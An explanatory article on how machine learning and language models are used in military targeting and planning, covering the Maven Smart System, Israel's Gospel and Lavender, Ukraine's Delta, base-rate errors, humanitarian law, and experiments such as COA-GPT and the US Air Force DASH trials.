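# Machine learning in military planning and targeting, and the AI arms race

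## What is machine learning, and where does it enter military decisions?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles and buildings in imagery, to rank possible targets, to match targets with weapons and to draft plans. The model usually sits inside a decision-support system, which gathers data and offers analyses or recommendations to the person who makes the decision. The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Ukraine and Israel have adopted systems of their own and that China is experimenting with them.

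### Fitting a model to examples

Older military software mostly follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a tool that calculates how far an aircraft can fly. The tool applies a simple formula to fuel and speed, so the same inputs always give the same answer and anyone can check the calculation. Nobody can write such a formula for recognising a missile launcher in a satellite photograph, because the launcher may be at any angle, half under a tree, or have snow or a tarpaulin on it.

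So developers collect thousands of photographs, and people label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and puts out a number, say between 0 and 1, for how closely the picture matches the ones with launchers in them. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation by a former naval officer, gives the general form. A function *h* turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and a loss function measures how far *ŷ* lies from the true label *y*. A classical choice is the Euclidean distance:

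L(ŷ, y) = √ Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

If a photograph shows a launcher (*y* = 1) and the model outputs 0.6, the loss is 0.4. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss and repeats the process with more examples, usually going through the whole collection many times. In deep learning, the function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, such as F(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), in which each layer works on the output of the one before. Real networks often have far more than three layers.

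Training adjusts a model only to reduce its loss. A launcher detector with a good score closely reproduces the labels that people gave its photographs. The score does not depend on whether a family lives in the house beside the launcher, unless someone labelled the houses too.

Training can also go wrong while the loss falls. The model may in effect memorise its training photographs and do badly on new ones, which engineers call overfitting. To catch this, they test the model on photographs held back from training. But those photographs usually come from the same collection. If every launcher in it stood in a desert, a high test score is little evidence that the model will recognise launchers in a pine forest.

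War makes this problem worse, because the enemy has good reason to look unlike the training data. Vasankari mentions new camouflage, misleading published doctrine and an old electronic warfare trick, in which jammers raise the background noise so gradually that surveillance radars raise their detection thresholds and attacking aircraft get closer before anyone notices. Armed forces also keep much of their data in classified systems with no internet connection, and often discard it after a single use, so developers may have little to train on. The ICRC report adds that learned systems can produce "error modes that are impossible to anticipate in testing" and may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. An ordinary image classifier normally gives an identical file the same score, but a small change to the picture can change the score a lot.

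A language model is trained in much the same way as an image classifier but does a very different job. An image classifier picks from a list of labels that its designers fixed in advance, and somebody could in principle go to the spot and check. A language model learns from text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) from the words before it, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting model can summarise an intelligence report it was not trained on, answer questions about it or draft an order. This breadth separates large language models from the narrow models that came before them. It also makes checking harder, since there is no fixed list of outputs and often no single right answer. A mistake may be an invented fact in the middle of a well-written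 paragraph.

### The targeting cycle

American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases. Suppose a commander has to keep a strait open to shipping while the enemy fires missiles at ships from the coast.

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: stop the missile fire, give priority to certain kinds of target, and let certain officers approve them.
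2. The staff study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, radars, stores and command posts, and develop individual targets from it. Analysts vet the intelligence behind each one. Officers then validate it, checking that it still matters to the objective and that an attack would comply with the law of war. They keep a separate no-strike list.
3. Specialists work out which weapons could achieve the effect, and estimate the collateral damage from each.
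4. The commander approves, changes or rejects the list of targets in order of priority, and the staff assign forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess whether the attacks worked, and the staff go round again.

The phases overlap in practice, and software can be used in nearly all of them. A classifier can search imagery for launchers in phase 2. Other tools can sort intelligence by likely relevance, pair weapons with targets, estimate damage or compare pictures from before and after a strike. The ICRC report describes a move from tools that describe to tools that predict and prescribe. Where an older system might label a vehicle as armoured, a newer one might give 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommend long-range artillery. The report also warns that errors can cascade. If a mapping tool puts a civilian building in the wrong place,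 all later analysis and planning for that area may repeat the mistake.

This process suits deliberate targets, which the staff choose and vet in advance, such as a missile store that has stood on the same hill for years. A launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel calls for dynamic targeting, which has six quicker steps within phase 5. Crews and analysts *find* a possible target, *fix* its identity and position, *track* it, *target* it (choose a weapon, check the restrictions, get a decision), *engage* it and *assess* the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of intelligence in both cases, but accept that a staff may know less about a dynamic target before attacking it. The two categories differ in the time available, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones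 and dynamic targets with mobile ones.

### The plans above the targets

Targeting serves plans made at higher levels. Political leaders set the aims of a war, a theatre commander turns those aims into a campaign, and staffs turn the campaign into operation orders and then daily instructions. At many of these levels, staffs follow roughly the same routine. According to Vasankari's summary, they receive a mission, analyse the situation, develop several courses of action (candidate plans), compare them by war-gaming, and issue orders for the one the commander picks.

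Aircraft receive their daily instructions in an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, staff need 72 to 96 hours beforehand to prepare it, so an air headquarters tends to have about five orders in hand at once, with one being assessed, one being carried out and three at different stages of preparation. Software that helps staff process targets faster does not by itself improve the strategy, and the same doctrine warns that people caught up in this daily rhythm can lose sight of the objective, so that execution turns into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

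### Boyd's loop

Officers often explain the value of speed with a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described decision-making as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A fighter pilot sees the other aircraft begin to turn (observe), interprets the turn using training and experience (orient), chooses a response (decide) and pulls the stick (act). The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. If one pilot completes the loop faster, the other is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

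Armed forces have since extended the model from the cockpit to whole headquarters. If a launcher can fire and hide again in twenty minutes, a staff that needs an hour to approve a strike will act too late to hit it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him at the start of their paper.

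But the loop has four steps, and a staff that simply races for speed tends to skip orienting. If it has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, it gains nothing by acting on the mistake sooner. Vasankari notes that speed-first readings of Boyd have been criticised, and argues that while speed matters a great deal in a single engagement, the success of a campaign depends on the quality and scope of the decisions.

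### Advice and autonomy

Public debate about military AI has long centred on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this focus, which also dominated talks at the United Nations, has overshadowed other uses that may have more influence on how wars go. One such use, decision-support systems, is the main subject here.

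The same model can serve in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. A drone that searches an area and dives on whatever its classifier labels a tank is an autonomous weapon. The same classifier is part of a decision-support system if it draws a box around the tank on an analyst's screen and nothing happens until a person acts. In the ICRC report, a decision is always a human act, even when the person does exactly what the software proposes.

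That is right as a matter of responsibility, but it leaves open how much the person decides. When one system combines the search, the identification and the choice of weapon into a single recommendation, the user may have nothing left to do but approve or reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes approval more likely. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which it sometimes weakens.

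### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Anyone who approves a strike has duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Three of these duties often come up in arguments about targeting software.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and fighters, not at civilians. An army may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road, even if soldiers' families buy their bread there. The ICRC adds that civilians may become targets if they take a direct part in the fighting.

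Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). This customary rule applies in both international and civil wars. Destroying one supply truck outside a full apartment block, with dozens of likely deaths, would plainly breach it. Chatham House (2018) stresses that the test depends on the harm an attacker could expect before or during the attack, so the outcome alone does not determine whether the attack was lawful. A collateral damage estimate can inform this judgement, but no formula converts deaths and military advantage into a common unit.

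Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and limit civilian harm. For example, a staff whose only photograph of a warehouse is a year old should get a new one before striking, if it can. It should strike at night if workers fill the neighbouring factory by day. IIHL (2021), the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, counts seven components in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which covers precautions, beginning with taking constant care to spare civilians and doing everything feasible to verify the target. Proportionality is a separate requirement. The ICRC holds that incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

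Each of these duties requires someone to gather information and weigh it, and the disputes over military machine learning begin there. Supporters expect faster analysis to let a staff take in more information, including information about civilians, while critics doubt that a person with minutes or seconds to approve a target can verify or weigh anything. People also disagree about whether a system fitted to labels or to text can understand what a strike does to human beings, and whether that matters if its recommendations are good. Rivalry between states may also lead a government that would prefer to go slowly to adopt these systems, for fear that its enemies will get through Boyd's loop first. Analysts differ on whether this amounts to an arms race and on how dangerous it is.

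## How does an AI-assisted targeting system work?

The Maven Smart System handles most of the targeting cycle in one program. It collects images, signals and reports, runs vision models over the images, plots the results on a shared map, and passes a proposed target from analyst to commander to gun crew. Only part of this is machine learning. The rest is databases, maps and electronic forms, which may well account for much of the speed that people credit to the AI.

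### Finding the launcher

When a missile launcher is on a coast road, a satellite may photograph the road, a drone may film it, and a receiver may pick up a burst of radar or radio. Maven takes in all of this. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among Maven's inputs during that war. Nadibaidze and colleagues also mention infrared and multispectral sensors, which record light that the eye cannot see. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, systems of this type can also take in weather reports, the positions of friendly units and social media posts.

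Vision models then search the pictures. Some work on still images, some on video, and some on synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army developed Maven, the software highlights images that may show something of interest, and an analyst reviews them. Users choose which models to run. Soldiers have switched models off when they noticed accuracy dropping, and when changing weather made one model perform worse, they got the developers to improve it.

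The models' accuracy is hard to determine. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run Maven, claimed in 2024 that they match or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But in one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Both could be true, because accuracy depends on conditions. For example, a tank is much easier to find on open sand than in snow.

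### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags if the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose a region holds 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 950 of the military vehicles, but it also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
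|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilian | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

So only 950 of the 5,900 alerts are correct, about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(military | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

An officer who hears that a system is "95% accurate" can easily make the serious mistake of treating each alert as 95% certain. The region has 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so even a small error rate on taxis and farm lorries produces many false alerts. Someone also has to check every alert, and at a minute each, 5,900 alerts take about 98 hours.

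The staff could set a stricter threshold so that the detector flags only the pictures with the highest scores. It might then catch 800 of the military vehicles and wrongly flag 495 civilian ones. About 62% of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss 200 military vehicles instead of 50.

Adding data sources can make the alerts more accurate. Suppose a radio receiver is also right 95% of the time on each kind of vehicle, and analysts keep only the vehicles that both it and the detector flag. About 903 military and 248 civilian vehicles remain on the list, so 78% of the alerts are correct. A third source of the same quality would raise that to nearly 99%. This is the best argument for a system like Maven, which puts reports from many sensors side by side.

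But the calculation assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, and often they won't. A baker's van parked inside an army base looks military from above, and it also sits among military radio signals, so both sources may get it wrong for the same reason. If the receiver wrongly confirms half of the detector's false alarms, instead of one in twenty, the share of correct alerts rises only to about 27%. If the sources all rest on the same out-of-date record, it may not rise at all. (A preliminary US assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Klare reports, blamed maps that did not show the building's change to civilian use.)

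The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the search area. On a road behind the front where one vehicle in five is military, the same detector working alone would be right in 83% of its alerts. A staff can therefore infer little about the alerts it will get in one place from an accuracy figure measured in another. Even a correct alert doesn't establish that a target is lawful, because military vehicles include ambulances, which the laws of war generally protect.

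### From the map to the gun

Officers call the combined map a common operating picture. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that on Maven's version, yellow boxes have marked potential targets such as ships and bases, and blue boxes have marked no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. The blue boxes help only if they cover the right buildings. Klare quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for the information on this map.

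An analyst who is satisfied that the launcher is real can nominate it as a target. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff prioritize them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

The next step is to pair the target with a weapon. According to Stanley, Maven identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike and generates courses of action, each with a direction of attack and a munition. Albergotti adds that the software accounts for the fuel a strike would need. For the launcher on the coast road, the choice might be between a rocket battery that can fire in a few minutes and an aircraft already overhead but low on fuel.

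The request then goes up the chain of command. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that once an officer approves it, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire straight to the artillery's control system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes an old source of error but also means one less occasion for somebody to look at them.

After the strike, analysts examine new images and store their damage assessment in Maven. If the launcher survived, it can go back on the list.

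### What the language model adds

The vision models label images, so they can't help with long intelligence reports. In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which according to Albergotti quickly scans relevant documents and summarises them.

Klare describes a more ambitious use of the combined system. Commanders can have it list radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce new lists, all within minutes. Klare does not separate Claude's role from that of Palantir's software, so the two accounts may be compatible. Albergotti's sources say that language models are not yet capable of making targeting decisions, though Palantir expects them to take on more of the planning.

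A launcher's rank among the targets in a province depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, so it cannot be determined from photographs alone.

Summaries can also leave out important details. Suppose a long report mentions, in one line near the end, that a workshop moved out of a building last year and a clinic moved in. If the summary omits that line, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it.

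Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute over permitted uses, and the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

### From drone video to Palantir

Project Maven began as a way to review drone video. American drones were filming the Middle East faster than people could watch the footage, and by 2019 they had gathered more than 4 million hours of it. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. It was officially called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it from day to day.

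Thousands of people helped label and sort the training data. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, 150,000 images had been hand-labelled by December 2017. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that by then the models were already supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

Google took part in Maven at first, because the Pentagon wanted leading computer vision researchers, who mostly worked at big technology companies. After its employees protested in 2018, Google did not renew its contract, and the programme continued with other companies. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies, and some of the people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, a contractor, brought them in and dropped them when better ones came along. Palantir was at one point a subcontractor too. It later became joint lead contractor as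 the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software, which were its central contribution. Many of the vision models came from elsewhere, although people often speak of Maven as Palantir's AI.

Cukor wanted to use AI to connect intelligence with operations, and found a willing partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Probasco quotes one soldier who said early on that AI for artillery didn't work.

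The developers then worked in 90-day cycles, timed to the exercises, with company engineers sitting beside the soldiers to hear their complaints. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting. In February 2024 US forces used it to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said people had double-checked its recommendations.

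### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven also comes from the corps. Probasco writes that about 20 people in its targeting cell, using Maven, could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later wrote more bluntly that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000.

For the original study, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many officers regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history, so it is a demanding standard. But the study gives no timings, target counts or error rates for either cell, so it is hard to say what "match" means. It most likely refers to speed, since General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress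 by targeting efficiency.

The two headcounts also seem to cover different groups. The 20 are the people in the cell, while the 2,000 are staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted", which sounds like a much wider group. Maven has a wider group too, made up of company engineers, image labellers and the analysts who keep its databases up to date. Counting them in the same way would reduce the ratio of 100 to 1, though by how much is unknown.

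The comparison also does not isolate the effect of machine learning. Probasco writes that without Maven, the firing process is manual from collecting the data to granting permission, and Army staff have no easy access to satellite images. Replacing this manual process with a shared database and an electronic approval form would save a lot of labour even if analysts found every target by eye. Better satellites and faster networks must also have helped over those nineteen years.

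The settings also differed, since the corps developed Maven in exercises with practice targets while the 2003 cell was working in a war. An exercise can show that a team processes targets quickly, but not how often it would kill the wrong people.

The claim also covers only Army fires, meaning artillery and missiles. Planned air strikes still have to wait for the air tasking cycle. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staff have recently done most of the work on the cycle's target lists in Excel and PowerPoint. They think software like Maven could shorten the cycle.

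A large saving in labour is plausible, and the corps' change of mind after 2020 is some evidence for it. But no one has shown that AI produces anything close to a hundredfold saving. Army leaders still hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, each on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

### A hundred thousand users

Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025, about 50,000 by January 2026, and over 100,000 by September, when the war in Iran was driving demand. The last two figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the contract to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget.

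Maven has continued to spread since September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November the Coast Guard included it in an updated plan for its future force (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

Not all of these 100,000 people choose targets. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, so many of the new users presumably never see a target list. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

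Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day, but that figure doesn't show how many of the targets Maven found. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed military sites tend to come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. For those sites, Maven may have done little more than help staff schedule the strike and choose the bomb.

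### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known tools are narrower than Maven, and the public knows about them mostly from anonymous soldiers. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other structures. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the Israeli targeting directorate combines material including drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements.

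According to media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch (2024), Gospel suggests four kinds of target: military targets, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. People chose that category, and Gospel only makes the policy quicker to carry out by proposing buildings that fit it.

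Lavender reportedly scores each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the score above which a person may become a target.

Human Rights Watch thinks the scores come from a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both kinds, launchers and non-launchers. An army has some examples of people it believes to be militants, but no labels for almost everyone else. The unlabelled group is mostly civilians, with an unknown number of militants among them. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the labelled cases share, and gives a high score to anyone in the larger group who resembles them. But without a set of confirmed civilians, nobody can directly measure how often the system marks civilians by mistake.

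The characteristics are indirect evidence of militancy. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals intelligence division Unit 8200, described a very similar machine. Its clues included being in a chat group with a suspected militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones and addresses in a war that drives most people from their homes.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on intelligence sources, reported in April 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That would be about 1.6% of the population, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that intelligence staff checked a sample of the names by hand in the first two weeks of the war and found 90% of them correct. After that, officers reportedly treated the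 list as an order and stopped checking it this way. They spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Previously, staff had verified that a person was a senior operative before approving an attack on them.

The 90% is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, so it compares with the 16% in the vehicle example, not the 95%. It is high by that standard, but if the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were flagged wrongly. The figure applies only to the threshold the staff used when they took the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold to get more names, a larger share of the new names would probably be wrong.

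Two of the sources also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. It had previously permitted none for low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. People set these allowances, not the software, but the software's errors add to the harm. If one name in ten is wrong, some of the allowances apply to strikes whose intended target is also a civilian.

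Another tool, Where's Daddy, reportedly alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function. The organization also warns that phone location alone is not accurate enough for this purpose, and that people in a war zone often change phones.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects most of this. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Gospel and Lavender as tools that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says that Gospel suggests objects for closer examination, and that Lavender is a database in which being listed is not enough to make someone a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must examine each case independently, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides on the strike after weighing the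 civilian harm expected from that strike alone. The IDF also told the Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That last denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something that relies on the same technology.

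Christopher Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds that the official statement and the account from Abraham's sources partly agree. In both, software analyses the data first and a human approves the result. They differ on how much checking happens in between, which is harder to judge. The official statement sets out what the rules require, and that is weak evidence against what the sources say people did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. But the sources are few and anonymous. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British think tank RUSI, concludes that speed seems to have mattered more than accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

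The pace of Israeli targeting is not in dispute. By its own figures, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, far more than in its earlier operations there. In 2022, before the war, its chief of staff said it was identifying as many targets in a month as it once had in a year.

### Delta

Ukraine's Delta system is more like Maven's shared map than Lavender's scores. The defence ministry built it with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. It gives commanders maps and real-time battlefield information, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish how often commanders use Delta or with what results.

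Other Ukrainian programs work alongside it, including Kropyva, which volunteers wrote in 2014 and 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use. A scout enters the coordinates of a Russian position on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest battery. Some experts would call such programs traditional software rather than AI, which again suggests how much speed an army can gain just by passing positions from one person to another.

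Ukraine's armed forces also mostly look for different targets, such as armoured columns on roads near the front. These are very likely to be military, so the base rate is high and false alarms are less common. Lavender reportedly searched a whole population for a small minority who wear no uniform and live among everyone else.

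## How is machine learning used to make military plans?

Before a brigade crosses a defended river, its staff must decide which bridges to use, who goes first and what to do if the enemy destroys a bridge. Machine learning can help with every step of the usual planning process, from mission analysis to written orders, though most of the public evidence comes from experiments, not wars.

### From mission to orders

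In mission analysis, the staff read the order from above and work out what they have to do, by when and with what. Much of this is reading, which suits a language model. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried Microsoft's Copilot on a handbook and a mission report and got good summaries. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, the answers changed for no apparent reason. In an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis and filled gaps in expertise, but people still had to check its work for realism.

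Next, the staff draft courses of action. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* gives five tests for a draft. The plan must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, be worth the sacrifices it requires, achieve the purpose, cover all the tasks and differ from the other candidates. A human staff usually has time for two or three candidates, while a language model can draft dozens. The extra drafts give the commander more choice only if they differ in substance, for example by attacking over different bridges.

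Wargaming means playing out each plan move by move, usually with an officer acting as the enemy. A language model can play the enemy instead, or a simulator can run the plan many times and count the losses. With either method, the result depends on how well the imagined enemy matches the real one. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the same college that used language models to make wargaming faster and more thorough.

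The staff then compare the plans, often by scoring them. Suppose plan A gets 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for limiting losses, while plan B gets 5 and 8. If speed counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 6.8 to 6.0. Software can do this arithmetic for a hundred plans at once, but somebody has to set the weights, which means deciding how many more deaths to accept for greater speed.

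Finally, the staff turn the chosen plan into orders for every unit. A language model can draft these quickly, and other software can check part of each draft because orders follow fixed formats.

### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, built a system that uses a language model to draft courses of action. In *COA-GPT*, they tested it on a river crossing in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and a related model for the versions that also took a map image as input.

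The prompt contains instructions, a few lines of military doctrine, the mission and the terrain. The mission is to cross from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The prompt also lists the exact position of every unit on both sides, which is far more than a real commander would know about the enemy. Within seconds, the model returns a named plan with a short description and one command for each friendly unit, either to advance to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

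A commander corrects the plan by typing objections in ordinary English. To keep the test consistent, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections. The first was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Scores rose after these corrections and varied less. This shows that the system can follow instructions, but the second correction is most of a battle plan, so some of the improvement is due to the person who wrote it.

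The simulated battle set 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat back over a bridge and each friendly unit lost:

score = 10 × (crossings + enemy losses − retreats − friendly losses)

If all 16 units cross, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 9 of its own scores 240, the same as a plan that destroys 10 and loses 2. A commander who has to fight again the next day would be unlikely to consider them equal. The rule also has no separate reward for taking the objective, although that was the purpose of the mission.

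Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs provide little more information than five would. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier programs that had learned the battle by trial and error, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT had no such training, but it beat all of them on average when given only text and no corrections.

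A human expert also played the battle 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. The best version of COA-GPT, after corrections, averaged 3.4% below the expert's score. It lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the others could change their orders throughout.

That was a handicap, but the enemy made the task easier by following a script. Its ground units defended fixed positions at three crossings, and its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. A plan made entirely in advance works best against an enemy that never changes its own. Newer language models would probably score higher than GPT-4 Turbo, but they would face the same passive enemy and the same odd scoring rule.

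### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared planning software with trained crews. After the first, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

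| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to known targets | Plan whole missions, with supporting forces |
| Human speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Workable human plans | Similar to software | 48% |
| Workable software plans | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

For DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the programme, said afterwards that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle: in one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*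 (2025) nevertheless reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes.

The software was about 400 times faster per option, but that figure leaves out the time needed to check its work. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten options for errors of this kind, generating and checking them would take about two minutes per option, compared with a little over five for the human crew. The software would then be less than three times as fast as the crew.

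Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A crew reading one company's solutions at that rate would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software could rank its solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. In practice a crew would look at the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of solutions.

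Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account of DASH-3 in September 2025, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by American, Canadian and British crews. This comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools, picked after the event, against an overall figure for the humans. Henley gives no average for the other tools.

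Ohlund offered further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people forgot some of it. The company with the 97% score had prepared by reworking the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use.

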